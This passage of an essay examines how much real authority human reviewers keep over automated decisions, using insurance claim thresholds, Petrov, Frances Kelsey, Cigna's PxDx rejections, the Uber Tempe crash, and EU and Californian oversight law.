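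The claims reviewer makes the decision, so she has more control over each case. But if she leaves a file unopened for a week, only the claimant has to wait. Her colleagues keep working and the insurer keeps collecting premiums. Her influence with her employer depends mostly on whether someone else could do her job. Managers will probably consult her before changing an exclusion if she is the only person left who remembers why the company worded it that way, but probably not if the company can replace her with a freelancer after two days of training.

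When a power plant shuts down unexpectedly, every hour of lost production costs money, and the senior engineer may be the only person who knows whether it is safe to restart. Managers can't easily overrule her, because they can't judge the risk themselves and would have to answer for an accident. Where the law also requires a licence and a minimum amount of practice, they can't replace her with an unqualified person who will agree with them. She has less authority if the owner buys standard equipment that the manufacturer can diagnose remotely.

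None of the three conditions is about how many exceptions a person handles. The engineer may face two serious stoppages a year, while the remote assistants answer questions all day.

### Who decides what counts as an exception

In an invented example, a large insurer receives a million claims a year and refers 2% of them to reviewers. If the reviewers overturn the software's proposal in 30% of those 20,000 claims, they change 6,000 decisions, or 0.6% of all outcomes. In general, people change r × v of all outcomes, where r is the share of cases referred and v is the share of those that reviewers overturn.

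Reviewers choose v, but management chooses r. It can raise the threshold so that the software refers only the most doubtful claims:

| Share referred | Files reviewed | Overturned | Share of all outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 15% | 0.75% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 30% | 0.60% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 45% | 0.45% |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 60% | 0.24% |

The overturned share rises with the threshold because the remaining files are the ones the software handles worst. A company in the bottom row could truthfully say that its reviewers overrule the software in most of the cases they see, even though they change fewer than half as many outcomes as when they overruled it 30% of the time.

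Management might have good reasons for the change. If the software has improved, fewer claims need a person. But a reviewer sees only that fewer files arrive, whether the software has improved or the company has decided to tolerate more mistakes.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He meant someone who can declare that the normal rules no longer apply, as a president might in an emergency. People sometimes quote the line to suggest that handling exceptional cases brings power, but the adjuster settles cases already marked as exceptional by a threshold that someone else set. If the threshold misses a case, she cannot declare it an exception herself.

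This power to sort cases may pass to software, which would then determine which ones people decide. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, a position paper on decisions in companies, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) propose an "orchestrator", human or AI, that assigns authority between people and machines. The assignment depends on whether the situation is routine, how serious a mistake would be, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible. For example, when a factory inspects the paint on car parts, software decides alone on familiar parts, but a person checks its decisions on new ones. The paper also suggests that a system could detect gaps in its own knowledge and request help.

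Marx and colleagues want the orchestrator to preserve a human fallback, partly by giving people work that it could automate. An organization could also let people decide what to examine. An adjuster might have the right to open any file, and a claimant might have the right to insist that a person handle the claim. The adjuster would have the most authority if she could suspend automatic flood rejections for a whole street. Her decision on the sunken car would then also protect the neighbours who have claimed for the same burst main.

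Judges have a similar power where courts follow precedent, since a ruling on one unusual case governs later ones. An adjuster has something close to this power if the insurer trains its next model on her decisions, because her reasoning about one sunken car could then affect hundreds of claims. But the insurer chooses which decisions to include, and it can ignore hers as easily as Australia's welfare department ignored the tribunal ruling against Robodebt.

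### Refusals that mattered

Counting changed outcomes treats every decision as equally important, but some matter more than all the rest. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, did not fully trust the system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

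Petrov's job was to report, and he had no formal authority to launch anything. But his superiors would have had only minutes to respond and could not easily check the warning, so his judgment carried great weight. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this, because urgency makes a boss depend on the person who has the information. Petrov also had information besides the alarm, including an engineer's understanding of the system's weaknesses. An officer who saw only the alarm would have had little basis for dismissing it.

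Nobody knows whether the Soviet leadership would have retaliated if he had reported an attack. His decision brought him no lasting power. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly, and the public did not learn his name until the 1990s.

Another famous refusal had more lasting effects. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application would take effect automatically unless the agency objected within 60 days. Kelsey repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and asked for more. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress then passed a law that ended automatic approval and required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked.

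Kelsey could stop the drug because the law allowed her to demand information and delay the sale until she got it. This gave her much more authority than someone who can only click a button to disagree with a recommendation. Her refusal also changed the rules for later drugs, but only because Congress acted on the scandal.

These examples show that a rare human decision can matter enormously. They are less useful for judging how much power such jobs usually carry, because people remember those who refused and turned out to be right. They mostly forget the officers and officials who approved something disastrous on the same evidence, or who held up something useful for no good reason.

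### Reviewers who only sign

A person may have the formal right to decide thousands of cases and in practice decide none. In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments the company considered appropriate for it. If the two did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor for rejection.

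According to internal documents obtained by the reporters, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 rejections would take about 100 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he and his colleagues did not open patients' files and could submit 50 rejections in ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster for routine procedures. It also pointed out that the reviews came after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from receiving care. But patients could still end up with the bill, and the company did not explain how a doctor could exercise medical judgment in 1.2 seconds. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, each doctor had full formal authority but almost no chance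 of being informed, so whoever wrote the list of accepted treatments made the decisions.

A signature can also make a person responsible for something she barely controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article with that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame and so protect the technology and its maker.

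In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but did not correctly identify her or predict her path. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever its own software was driving. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and they criticized Uber for failing to supervise its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

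Vasquez could have braked, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a car drive itself for hours, and the company faced no criminal penalty for the crash.

Responsibility can strengthen a reviewer's position. An engineer who could lose her licence has a good reason to refuse to sign until she has seen the test results, and her employer can't finish the project without a signature. A reviewer gains this leverage if she can refuse safely and her employer can't ask someone else instead. If she would be fired for refusing, personal liability only adds to the risks she faces.

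Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies cause harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame staff for its errors. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review both before going ahead.

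This moves the important human decision earlier. In Australia, it would have meant a public review of Robodebt's method before the first letters went out.

### What oversight laws secure

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI used for purposes it classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system, and must remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

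The Act rightly asks for competence and authority, but as Gan and Gan point out, it does not specify how people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without it. An organization that trained its overseers thoroughly in the first year could still meet the wording of the law long after their skill had faded.

The rules are also not yet in force. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The list of high-risk uses covers pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention car insurance claims, so these articles probably would not apply to the adjuster's work.

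An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may help the owner of the sunken car. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they significantly affect a person. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* (2026) notes that regulators do not accept a token review as a way around this rule. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and enough knowledge to consider all the relevant data. The article argues that a law can guarantee that reviewers are able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should. It recommends requiring overseers to show that they can overrule the system, which a regulator could test with planted errors.

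In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on a case in which a bank refused a loan because of an automated score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By this reasoning, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR merely by having an employee pass on the software's answer.

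In September 2026 California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. Such a rule at least ensures that a worker can find out who dismissed him and argue with that person. It may also slow mass dismissals, if each one takes a manager some time. How much more it protects the worker depends on what the manager knows. A supervisor who has worked beside him for three years may know that his output fell because he was training two new colleagues, so she can reject the software's recommendation with some confidence. A manager who oversees 300 delivery drivers through an app may know only the score the software gave each driver.
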